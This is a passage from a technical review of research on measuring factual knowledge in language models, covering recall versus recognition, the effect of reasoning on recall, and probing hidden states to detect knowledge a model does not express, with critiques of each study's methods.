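Models do worse on obscure facts, and earlier researchers mostly took this to mean that the models had not stored them. To test this, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Thinking narrowed the recall gap to 12.5 points.

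Page views only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in training text, but the pattern fits the experiments with invented biographies. A rare fact is likely to appear in fewer wordings and settings, which would make it harder for a model to recall from the question alone.

Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5, for example, passed both reverse questions for 74% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 83% for the direct ones. Thinking reduced this difference from 9 points to 2. But with multiple-choice options, the reverse questions were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four.

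The multiple-choice results show that the models have information they fail to use when they answer reverse questions without options. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. The first inference goes too far because, as with the novelist born in Dublin, a model can check a name it is shown by using a link in one direction only, here from Love and Money to its bassist. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that models store the two directions of a fact as separate entries, which is another reason for caution.

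### Cues, guesses and elimination

The encoding test also requires the model to generate the answer, though a helpful context makes this easier, so it can miss knowledge that the model never outputs. WikiProfile would record an encoding failure if the model did not write the right answer in either context, even if a probe could pick it out.

The test can also overcount encoded facts, because the context may help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to screen out easy guesses in their instructions for selecting facts, which exclude, for example, "South Africa" as the missing end of a sentence about an airline based in Johannesburg. Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test on only 14% of the facts, so the contexts do not give the answers away to a weak model, but a stronger model may guess much better. Testing models on facts that became public after their training would show how often the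 context alone is enough.

Even when the model retrieves the answer from memory, the context contains cues that the question lacks. The opening of the article names the other three founders of Love and Money, while the direct question mentions only that they came from Friends Again. Some recall failures may therefore occur because the question contains too few cues.

The finding of near-complete encoding is also limited to facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, an unusually favourable kind of text because developers are likely to include it in training data. The finding is weak evidence about whether models encode facts that appear only in an obscure report.

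Other design choices seem to matter less. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and marked the answers, but a second marker based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers. Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. The leading models still encoded nearly all the facts when the pass mark rose from half the answers correct to 99%.

The multiple-choice results need more care, because a model can reach the right answer by elimination. The reverse question about Paterson offers Friends Again as an option but also names it as the founders' previous band, so a model can rule it out and choose among the other three. Random guessing among those three would get at least five of eight answers right only about 9% of the time, so a model would rarely pass by luck. But it could pass without knowing the fact if it consistently found the correct name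 more plausible than the other two. In the direct version, a model could rule out James Grant and Stuart Kerr if it knew that they played guitar and drums.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares three tests on the same questions: choosing among options, judging a single proposed answer, and writing an answer. On MMLU-Pro and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, choosing was much easier than judging or writing, and judging was almost as hard as writing. This suggests that models do better on multiple choice partly because the options themselves help. Many of these questions require reasoning, however, so the result may not apply to recalling a fact such as a bassist's name.

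### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Naming a bassist, unlike doing a long calculation, has no obvious steps to write out, so Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for why thinking helps. It might make the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by chance. It might also let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help it retrieve a stored answer.

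More variety would produce an occasional right answer but would not make a model right more consistently. In the models trained to think, thinking increased the number of facts they got right in nearly all eight answers, which rules out variety as the main explanation. The Gemma models, which had only a prompt to reason step by step, mostly became more likely to give at least one right answer but less consistently right.

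The evidence that thinking helps through retrieval rather than inference is weaker. Thinking helped much more with facts that a model had encoded than with facts it had not, recovering only 5–20% of the latter, as one would expect if it helps models retrieve stored answers. But as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer the answer.

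In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models that can answer with thinking switched on or off. They drew up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions. Thinking raised the chance that at least one answer was right for every model, and nearly doubled it in some cases. With thinking, models can therefore reach answers that repeated sampling without it would usually miss.

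Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation, regardless of what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. The accuracy of a single answer rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less. Past some length, adding more filler became counterproductive, and no amount of it matched real reasoning on a measure that gives more weight to larger numbers of samples.

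Recalling related facts also helps models answer correctly. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then turned thinking off and gave the model the facts from its own list, after removing any that revealed the answer, and it again answered correctly. When they instead gave it meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, such lists of facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

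False facts in a model's own reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of the answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which could explain some of the difference, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

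Models do not seem to make the best use of thinking by default when recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models recalled facts better when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they did not need for mathematics or programming. Reinforcement learning on factual questions also improved their recall. Existing training may have taught these models to reason towards an answer better than it taught them to search their memory for one.

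### A later model

Google and OpenAI have released newer models since the WikiProfile study, but Calderon and colleagues' August 2026 summary still covers the same 13 models. Davidson and colleagues, whose fine-tuning experiments showed models recognizing invented facts before they could recall them, provide related evidence on a somewhat later model, GPT 5.4.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same order in real facts from 2002 to 2024. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash for closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of professional basketball games and winning lottery numbers. To measure recognition, they tested whether each model accepted the correct value and rejected an altered one, so that it could not find the answer by eliminating other options.

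The models tended to fail at both recall and recognition for older or little-covered events. As coverage increased, they first became able to recognize the right values and then to recall them. They reached the recall stage earliest for stock prices and did not fully reach it for lottery numbers in any year. This matches the fine-tuning results, although Davidson and colleagues had to infer from the topic and date how much training text there was about each event. The models may also be able to recognize a stock price without knowing it exactly, since a rough idea of the market's level that year could be enough to rule out an altered figure.

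### Correct answers among the probable tokens

Researchers who can see a model's probabilities can also check how close it came to writing the right answer. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with Hits@k, the percentage of questions for which a token matching the correct answer is among the model's k most probable tokens. In the paper's opening example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to the correct answer, Olympia.

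They tested nine open models on questions about general knowledge, films and books, with a prompt that allowed the reply "unsure". The table shows Llama 3 8B's results on general knowledge, first for the most frequently mentioned subjects and then for the least frequently mentioned.

| Measure | Frequent subjects | Rare subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct written answers | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| Hits@5 | 48.3% | 36.9% |
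| Hits@10 | 61.3% | 49.5% |
| Hits@100 | 90.5% | 87.1% |

Tao and colleagues attribute the difference between the share of correct written answers and Hits@k to knowledge the model has but does not express. Their rule for a match is too loose to support this interpretation. A token counts if it shares three consecutive letters with the correct answer, so "Ethiopia" would count as a match for "Olympia". If an unrelated token had a 2% chance of matching, a list of 100 such tokens would contain at least one match 87% of the time. Chance matches would also explain why Hits@100 is nearly as high for rare subjects as for frequent ones, while the share of correct written answers is only about half as high for rare subjects.

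Even an exact match would be weak evidence that a model knows the capital of Washington. The model might rank "Olympia" highly just because it is a city in the state, without associating it with the state government. To show that the model knows the capital, a test has to compare the right answer with plausible wrong ones.

A second experiment gives a more cautious estimate. When a model was about to reply "unsure", Tao and colleagues blocked that reply and other uninformative tokens, took the most probable remaining token, and let the model continue. On frequent subjects, the share of correct answers rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B, but only from 16.5% to 16.7% for Mistral 7B. Letting models say "unsure" therefore suppresses some correct answers, but far fewer than Hits@100 suggests. Some of the recovered answers may also be lucky guesses.

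### The Generative AI Paradox

While the studies above suggest that models recognize more than they can produce, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that models are better at producing text and images than at understanding them. The claim is about how models compare with people:

g(human) = g(model) ⇒ u(human) − u(model) > ε

Here g measures how well a person or model generates on a given task, u measures how well they understand it, and ε is a sizeable margin. This means that a person who generates as well as a model should understand the task considerably better than the model does.

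The study measured understanding in two ways. In the selective test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote responses for 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article, and also chose the best response from a list. At least one model did better than people at writing but worse at choosing on ten of the datasets, and both models did so on seven.

The gap depended heavily on which wrong options were offered. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives came from unrelated articles, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors. People were accurate in both cases. However, the researchers created the subtly wrong summaries by swapping names in the article and having GPT-4 summarize the altered version, so GPT-4 may have preferred them partly because they were in its own style.

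In the interrogative test, a model answered questions about text it had just generated. It often made mistakes, and people did better on the same questions. Some of the examples are debatable. In one, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends building a house, then answered that the story suggested the plumbing came after the walls. The researchers marked this as wrong because builders normally install plumbing first, but the story does mention the walls first. The study also included images, but one system drew them and others answered the questions, so those results do not compare two abilities of the same model.

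GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones, but later work found similar failures. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) describes GPT-4 answering a question correctly and then misjudging the same answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, smaller models were worse at judging answers than larger ones, and judging answers gave little or no advantage over writing them.

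These results are compatible with WikiProfile because the two studies make different comparisons. Suppose a model recalls 60% of a set of facts and recognizes 80%, while a person who also recalls 60% recognizes 95%. The model recognizes more than it recalls, as in WikiProfile, but less than a person with equal recall, as in the paradox.

The tasks also differ in how much choice the writer has. Many summaries of an article are acceptable, and the writer needs to produce only one, so it can leave out any detail that seems doubtful. A judge has to check whatever details someone else included. A question about a bassist has only one right answer, so the writer has no such choice, and seeing the name among the options helps.

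One result in the paradox study fits this explanation. The researchers gave GPT-4 strict instructions, such as to write a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the last. With so little freedom in what to write, GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its sentences followed the instructions than at following them.

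## How a probe is trained, and what its accuracy can show

Probes can reveal information that written answers and token probabilities cannot, because it never reaches the model's output. They take little compute to train, but it is often hard to tell what a successful probe has detected.

### From labelled examples to a score

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly before it had written anything. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, as follows:

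1. Ask the model thousands of trivia questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Record the hidden states at the last token of each question, at many layers.
3. At each layer, fit a classifier that turns the hidden state into a score.
4. Choose the best layer using 10,000 questions set aside for this purpose.
5. Test the probe on new questions, including questions of other kinds.

The usual classifier is logistic regression:

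p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for questions the model got right and low for the others.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. Two questions that the model answered correctly gave (3, 1) and (2, 2), and two that it got wrong gave (1, 2) and (0, 1). The averages are (2.5, 1.5) for right answers and (0.5, 1.5) for wrong ones. We can use their difference, (2, 0), as w and set b = −3 so that p is 0.5 halfway between the averages. For a new question with hidden state (2.2, 0.4), w·h + b = 4.4 − 3 = 1.4, so p is about 0.80. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used this difference between averages instead of fitting a full logistic regression.

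Real hidden states have thousands of numbers. A probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit 1,000 training examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative. The layer also has to be chosen on data separate from the test questions, because the best of many layers can score well by chance. If none of 32 layers held any relevant information, accuracy on 100 test questions would still vary by about 5 points around 50%, and the best of 32 independent results would be about 60%.

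Researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three right answers score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. As in the Volvo example, a probe can rank well but give poor yes-or-no verdicts if the cut-off is in the wrong place. The probe for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.84 on questions about which country a city is in, but its verdicts were only 50% accurate with the cut-off learned from trivia questions.

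### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task from its training examples. If a hidden state encodes only that the current word is "dog", a probe can learn from labelled sentences that "dog" is a noun, even if the model does not represent which words are nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk by training probes on meaningless labels. For a probe that sorts words into 45 parts of speech, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. The model's training did not involve these labels, so a probe could predict them only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

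The table shows their results for hidden states from the first layer of ELMo, an older language model. The linear probe works like logistic regression, and the other probes add a layer of intermediate units.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 intermediate units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

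All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the largest could memorise almost any labelling, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Low selectivity leaves open whether the probe relied on something irrelevant, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, but it does not show that the information is missing.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which helps it to memorise. If so, accuracy on random labels depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks on similar grounds, after a probe that had looked highly selective in other tests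 scored 74% on random labels.

A control also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it reach the right answer when copied into another run. Early states helped more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position alone. All 50 probes in the main analysis did worse with labels shuffled among states at the same position than with the real labels. AUROC was lower by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes had detected more than position.

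### The text already contains the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between a probe that learns a task and a hidden state that encodes the answer. A model with fixed parameters computes its hidden states from the text alone. If S is the text, R the hidden states and T some property of the text, then:

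I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

*I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a text can lose information about it but cannot add any. If every text produces different hidden states, one could in principle recover the text from them, so no information is lost and the two sides are equal. On this measure, a model's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence it is processing.

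Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of the information present. They also object to penalising probes for memorising, since people learn much of a language by memorising words.

But this measure ignores how hard it is to extract the information. The text "8051", for example, contains full information about the number's prime factors, but finding them takes a search. If a simple probe could read "83" from a hidden state, that state would contain no more information about the factors than the text does, but the model would already have done the search.

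Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this point and recommend that future work define and measure how easily information can be extracted. Their own comparison of BERT's hidden states with fastText word representations, which ignore context, shows why this matters. In theory, BERT's states contain at least as much information about parts of speech, but the estimates were lower for BERT in six of eleven languages because the probes had too little training data to extract everything.

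*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes accounting for this effort by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. For example, a sender might transmit 1,000 yes-or-no labels one at a time while the recipient trains a probe on those received so far. Before the probe has learned anything, each label takes one bit. Once the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, each takes 0.15 bits. The total is about 237 bits if the probe reaches that point after 100 labels, and about 830 if it needs 800. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the information was much easier to extract in the first case.

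The same reasoning applies to facts about the world. The question "Who makes the Volvo B58?" always has the same answer, so in the information-theoretic sense the question already contains it. But a probe trained only on questions about other things can't have learned from its training who makes this bus. If it identifies the right company, the association must come from the model, unless something else gives the answer away. When a probe is tested on new facts, memorised labels are therefore less of a concern than clues that correlate with right answers.

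### Estimating knowledge before an answer

*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) estimated how much a model knows about a subject from the subject's name alone. The researchers gave the model the text "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the name over three layers, about three-quarters of the way up the model. A probe used this average to predict the share of questions about the subject that the model would answer correctly. The data covered 3,472 subjects with about five questions each, and the test subjects did not appear in training.

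Across six models with up to 13 billion parameters, the predicted and actual shares had correlations of 0.58 to 0.68. A correlation of 0.64, for example, accounts for about 41% of the variation between subjects. Views of a subject's Wikipedia page had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.32 with the actual shares. Fame may explain more than this suggests, because page views are very unevenly distributed. When Gottesman and Geva predicted the accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B, a measure based on the logarithm of page views reached a correlation of 0.65, almost the same as the probe's 0.66.

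A fine-tuning experiment provides stronger evidence that the probe detected something about the model. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on paragraphs about one subject at a time. The model became less accurate on other subjects, but the probe's predictions for them hardly changed. They selected 85 subjects with this pattern. Accuracy on these had dropped from 50% to 24%, while the probe's prediction had moved from 46% to 49%. When they copied the subject's hidden states from a middle layer into the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers in between, accuracy returned to within about one point of its original level. The fine-tuned model still had the knowledge about these subjects, but its later layers were keeping it out of the answers.

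The probe gives only one estimate per subject. It may predict that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but not whether the model will correctly name the military academy he attended.

The probes in *No Answer Needed* make a prediction for each question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained them only on trivia and compared them with a classifier that used a separate OpenAI model's representations of the question text, and with the confidence that the tested model stated when asked. The table shows each method's AUROC for Mistral 7B.

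| Test questions | Probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.570 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.760 | 0.673 | 0.625 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.710 | 0.705 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782 | 0.493 | 0.617 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.645 | 0.638 | 0.558 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.525 |

For five of the six models, the text classifier predicted success on trivia better than the probe. The probe usually did better on new kinds of question, though Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence was a better predictor than its probe on simple arithmetic (0.913 versus 0.835). On GSM8K, the probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 for every model. As few as 160 training questions were enough to train a useful probe.

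Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain information about the model's own competence beyond what the meaning of the question provides. The comparison with OpenAI representations does not quite establish this, because those representations may generalize less well to new kinds of question.

The probe's mistakes also suggest that it partly detects familiar subjects. Among the questions Mistral 7B got wrong, one of the highest-scoring was about the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, which the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" tended to score lowest.

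### Knowledge or difficulty?

Most models know Albert Einstein's birth year, but few know a minor wrestler's. A probe that only distinguished famous people from obscure ones would therefore predict success fairly well for almost any model.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested how much a probe can predict from a question's topic by reducing each question to its names and nouns. The model read only "This text discusses" and a list of these terms, and a probe predicted whether it would answer the full question correctly. On three sets of factual questions, this probe kept 54% to 75% of the original probe's advantage over chance. Much of what the original probes detected therefore came from the topic.

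*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the hidden states of small models added at most about 3 percentage points to the accuracy of predictions based on features of the prompt and the category of question, which was within the variation between test runs. The study argues that a model has no need to represent whether its answer is correct, since this depends on the world as well as on the answer. Training does put some pressure on a model to track how reliable its associations are, because overconfident predictions raise the loss, but this is different from tracking whether its answer is correct.

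### Using another model's hidden states

If a probe detects only how difficult a question is, one trained on another model's hidden states should predict correctness just as well. Ashuach and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. To predict whether Llama would answer correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states and others on Qwen's and Gemma's hidden states for the same questions. They trained all the probes on the same labels, which recorded whether Llama had answered correctly.

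On the full test sets, Llama's and Qwen's own hidden states gave no reliable advantage. Gemma's gave one on factual questions, but they were usually also the best at predicting how the other models would do, so they may simply represent questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe that used Gemma's states to predict perfectly whether Gemma would be right on factual questions could therefore predict whether Llama would be right with about 80% accuracy, without detecting anything specific to Llama.

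They therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result. A model's own hidden states now gave a significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but not in mathematics.

The reported advantage of about 5% is smaller than it sounds, because it is a share of the distance between the rival probe's AUROC and a perfect score. A follow-up added the larger Qwen 3 32B as a rival. For the original three models, the nine differences in AUROC, each averaged over layers, were only 0.015 to 0.034, and two were no longer significant. The largest, for Gemma on the trivia dataset, was a rise from about 0.50 to 0.53. Choosing the best layer for each probe increased this difference to 0.081.

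The test also puts the rival probes at a disadvantage. During training, signs that Gemma would succeed were usually signs that Llama would too, but on the selected questions they always predict the wrong outcome for Llama. The advantage of a model's own probe is still evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, since features shared by all the models would not consistently favour that probe. But these misleading signs partly account for the size of the advantage.

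The contrast between facts and mathematics makes sense. Whether a model can name a bassist depends on what its training text contained and what it stored, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself, so any model can detect it. For facts, the advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, as we would expect if the advantage came from retrieving stored associations.

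### Errors that look like knowledge

A probe may also detect that a model is retrieving information, but not whether that information is correct. A model asked where Barack Obama was born might answer "Chicago", a city it strongly associates with him. For a person it has no information about, it might name a city almost at random. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of answer an associated hallucination and the second an unassociated hallucination.

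To tell associated errors from unassociated ones, the researchers stopped attention from carrying information from the subject's name to the position where the model answers. If this changed the model's output probabilities more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. Of Llama 3 8B's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. They then tested how well several methods distinguished correct answers from each kind of error, again measured by AUROC.

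| Method (Llama 3 8B) | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored associations, not whether its answer is true. Their result for attention is partly a product of using attention to sort the errors, but the hidden-state probes show the same pattern. A probe can therefore score well on average but poorly on associated errors, which are also more misleading because they tend to concern well-known subjects.

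Even so, the best probe scores 0.69, well above chance, on a comparison where popularity and answer probability don't help. Hidden states may therefore contain some information about correctness beyond familiarity. Difficulty could still explain part of this result, since some kinds of question lead to wrong associations more often than others.

### Holding the question fixed

One way to rule out question difficulty as the source of a probe's accuracy is to compare right and wrong attempts at the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this using the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer. In 73 test pairs, a probe scored the successful attempt higher 74% of the time. However, a simple classifier based on the words in those 48 tokens reached 75%, so the probe may have detected only what a reader could find in the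 text.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a similar problem with written answers, where a classifier using ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes. Its ant task removes such clues. The model is given an ant's moves on a grid and a proposed final position, and must judge whether that position is right. The wrong positions are the true end points of other paths, so a classifier given only the proposed position scored exactly 0.5. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own output. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing out its steps, the scores were only 0.58 and 0.54. On short paths, the probe therefore detected more than the output revealed, and the wording of the answer can't explain the difference, though the task requires the model to calculate a position rather than recall a fact.

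## Probing for facts a model never writes in a thousand attempts

Difficulty cannot explain why a probe scores one answer above another when both answer the same question. Gekhman and colleagues used such comparisons in *Inside-Out*. They asked three small models about obscure facts, collected a thousand answers to each question, and tested whether a probe could sort right answers from wrong ones better than the models' own output probabilities.

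### Measuring knowledge by ranking answers

Their measure, K, starts from a list of plausible answers to one question. It pairs every right answer on the list with every wrong one. A scoring method S, such as string probability or a probe, wins a pair if it gives the right answer the higher score:

K = (number of pairs with S(right) > S(wrong)) / (number of pairs)

If there are several ways to word the question, K is the average over the wordings. The strict version, K*, is 1 if K is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. A method that ranks 99 out of 100 pairs correctly therefore has a K of 0.99 and a K* of 0.

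K resembles the AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question. A probe that gave the same high score to every answer about a famous person, and the same low score to every answer about an obscure one, could have a good AUROC over a whole dataset. Its K would be zero, because ties do not count as wins. K also depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly placed cut-off between "true" and "false" does not affect it.

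Gekhman and colleagues call a scoring method external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, and internal if it can use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, for some internal method:

average K (internal) > highest average K of any external method + Δ

The margin Δ rules out trivial differences. In the experiment, it was set by requiring the difference to be statistically significant. A probe also must not have been trained on the facts it is tested on, because the knowledge might then come from the probe rather than the model.

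### The Volvo B58, pair by pair

Gemma 2 9B's answers about the maker of the Volvo B58 show how K works. The list has two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight right-wrong pairs. The table shows which pairs each method ranks correctly.

| Right answer against wrong answer | String probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses against BMW | no | no | yes | yes |
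| Volvo Buses against BMW Group | no | no | tie | yes |
| Volvo Buses against BMW engines | no | no | yes | yes |
| Volvo Buses against Stellantis | no | no | yes | yes |
| Volvo against BMW | no | no | no | yes |
| Volvo against BMW Group | yes | no | no | yes |
| Volvo against BMW engines | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Volvo against Stellantis | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| K | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

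Length normalisation takes the nth root of the probability of an answer with n tokens, so that long answers aren't penalised for their length. Here it raises "BMW Group" from 0.001 to 0.114, just above "Volvo" at 0.110, and so misorders a pair that plain string probability orders correctly. Counting P(True)'s tie as half correct would raise its K from 0.625 to about 0.69.

The scores depend heavily on which wrong answers are in the list. If it had contained only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would have scored perfectly. Gekhman and colleagues therefore took the wrong answers from the model's own output, which includes tempting ones such as "BMW".

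### How the experiment worked

For each model, the experiment had five steps:

1. Take about 1,700 questions based on the database Wikidata. They ask who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. The researchers chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess and leave little room for argument.
2. Have the model answer each question once by greedy decoding and 1,000 times by sampling at temperature 1.
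3. Have a larger model from another family, Qwen2.5 14B, mark the answers against Wikidata's.
4. Add Wikidata's answer to the list if the model never wrote it. This was necessary for 64% of the questions.
5. Score every answer on the list by string probability, its length-normalised form, P(True) and a linear probe.

The three models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in their assistant versions.

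The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, nearly all of which the model probably knew, since it had answered them correctly by greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one, obtained by sampling at temperature 2 until the model made a mistake. They call this knowledge-aware probing. If they had used whatever the model wrote, most right answers would have come from questions it knew and most wrong ones from questions it didn't. The probe might then have learned to detect whether the model knew the subject, which is useless for ranking several answers to one question. Made-up wrong answers could cause a different problem, because the model would assign them low probability and the probe might learn to detect that instead. The researchers did not test whether either problem would have arisen.

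### The size of the gap

The probe had a higher average K than all three external methods in each of the 12 combinations of model and relation. Its relative advantage over the best external method averaged 40% (a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, is 40%). The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which leaves about 49% for Mistral.

The researchers also dropped the roughly 8% of questions for which every sampled answer was right. As they note, all the methods would have a K of 1 on these, so including them would shrink the relative gap. In the example just given, the averages would become 0.54 and 0.72, and the gap would fall from 40% to 34%.

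P(True) was the best external method in every combination. The models could thus recognize many answers that they were unlikely to write, as in the tests of recall and recognition, so this part of their knowledge is not hidden in the formal sense. How well P(True) performed also explains much of the difference in the gap between models. Llama's gap is small because its P(True) did well. A large gap can result from poor P(True) performance just as easily as from informative hidden states.

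### Fully known and never written

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Adding Wikidata's answer to the list let the researchers ask whether the probe would recognize it anyway. They give two figures:

- In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the added answer above every wrong one, although the model had never written it.
- In 7.2% of the questions, K* was 1, the model had not written a correct answer in any wording, and the added answer had a string probability below 0.01.

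The paper does not explain the difference, but the probability limit is very unlikely to be the cause. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples, so nearly every unsampled answer already meets that condition. The requirement that no correct wording appeared is the more likely cause. It would exclude the Volvo case, where the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" but did write "Volvo".

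Luck in the probe's ranking probably explains a small part of the 9%, mostly on questions with short lists. A random ranking would put the correct answer first one time in five on a list with four wrong answers, but only one time in 201 on a list with 200. The questions about spouses drew more than 200 different answers each on average.

A model may still be able to generate an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples. An answer with a 0.1% probability per sample has a 37% chance of being missed. Some of the missing answers might appear in 10,000 samples, but someone who asks the question once would be very unlikely to see them.

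### Choosing among the samples

A probe that recognizes right answers could improve a model's accuracy by choosing among the model's samples. The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
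| Highest string probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with Wikidata's answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

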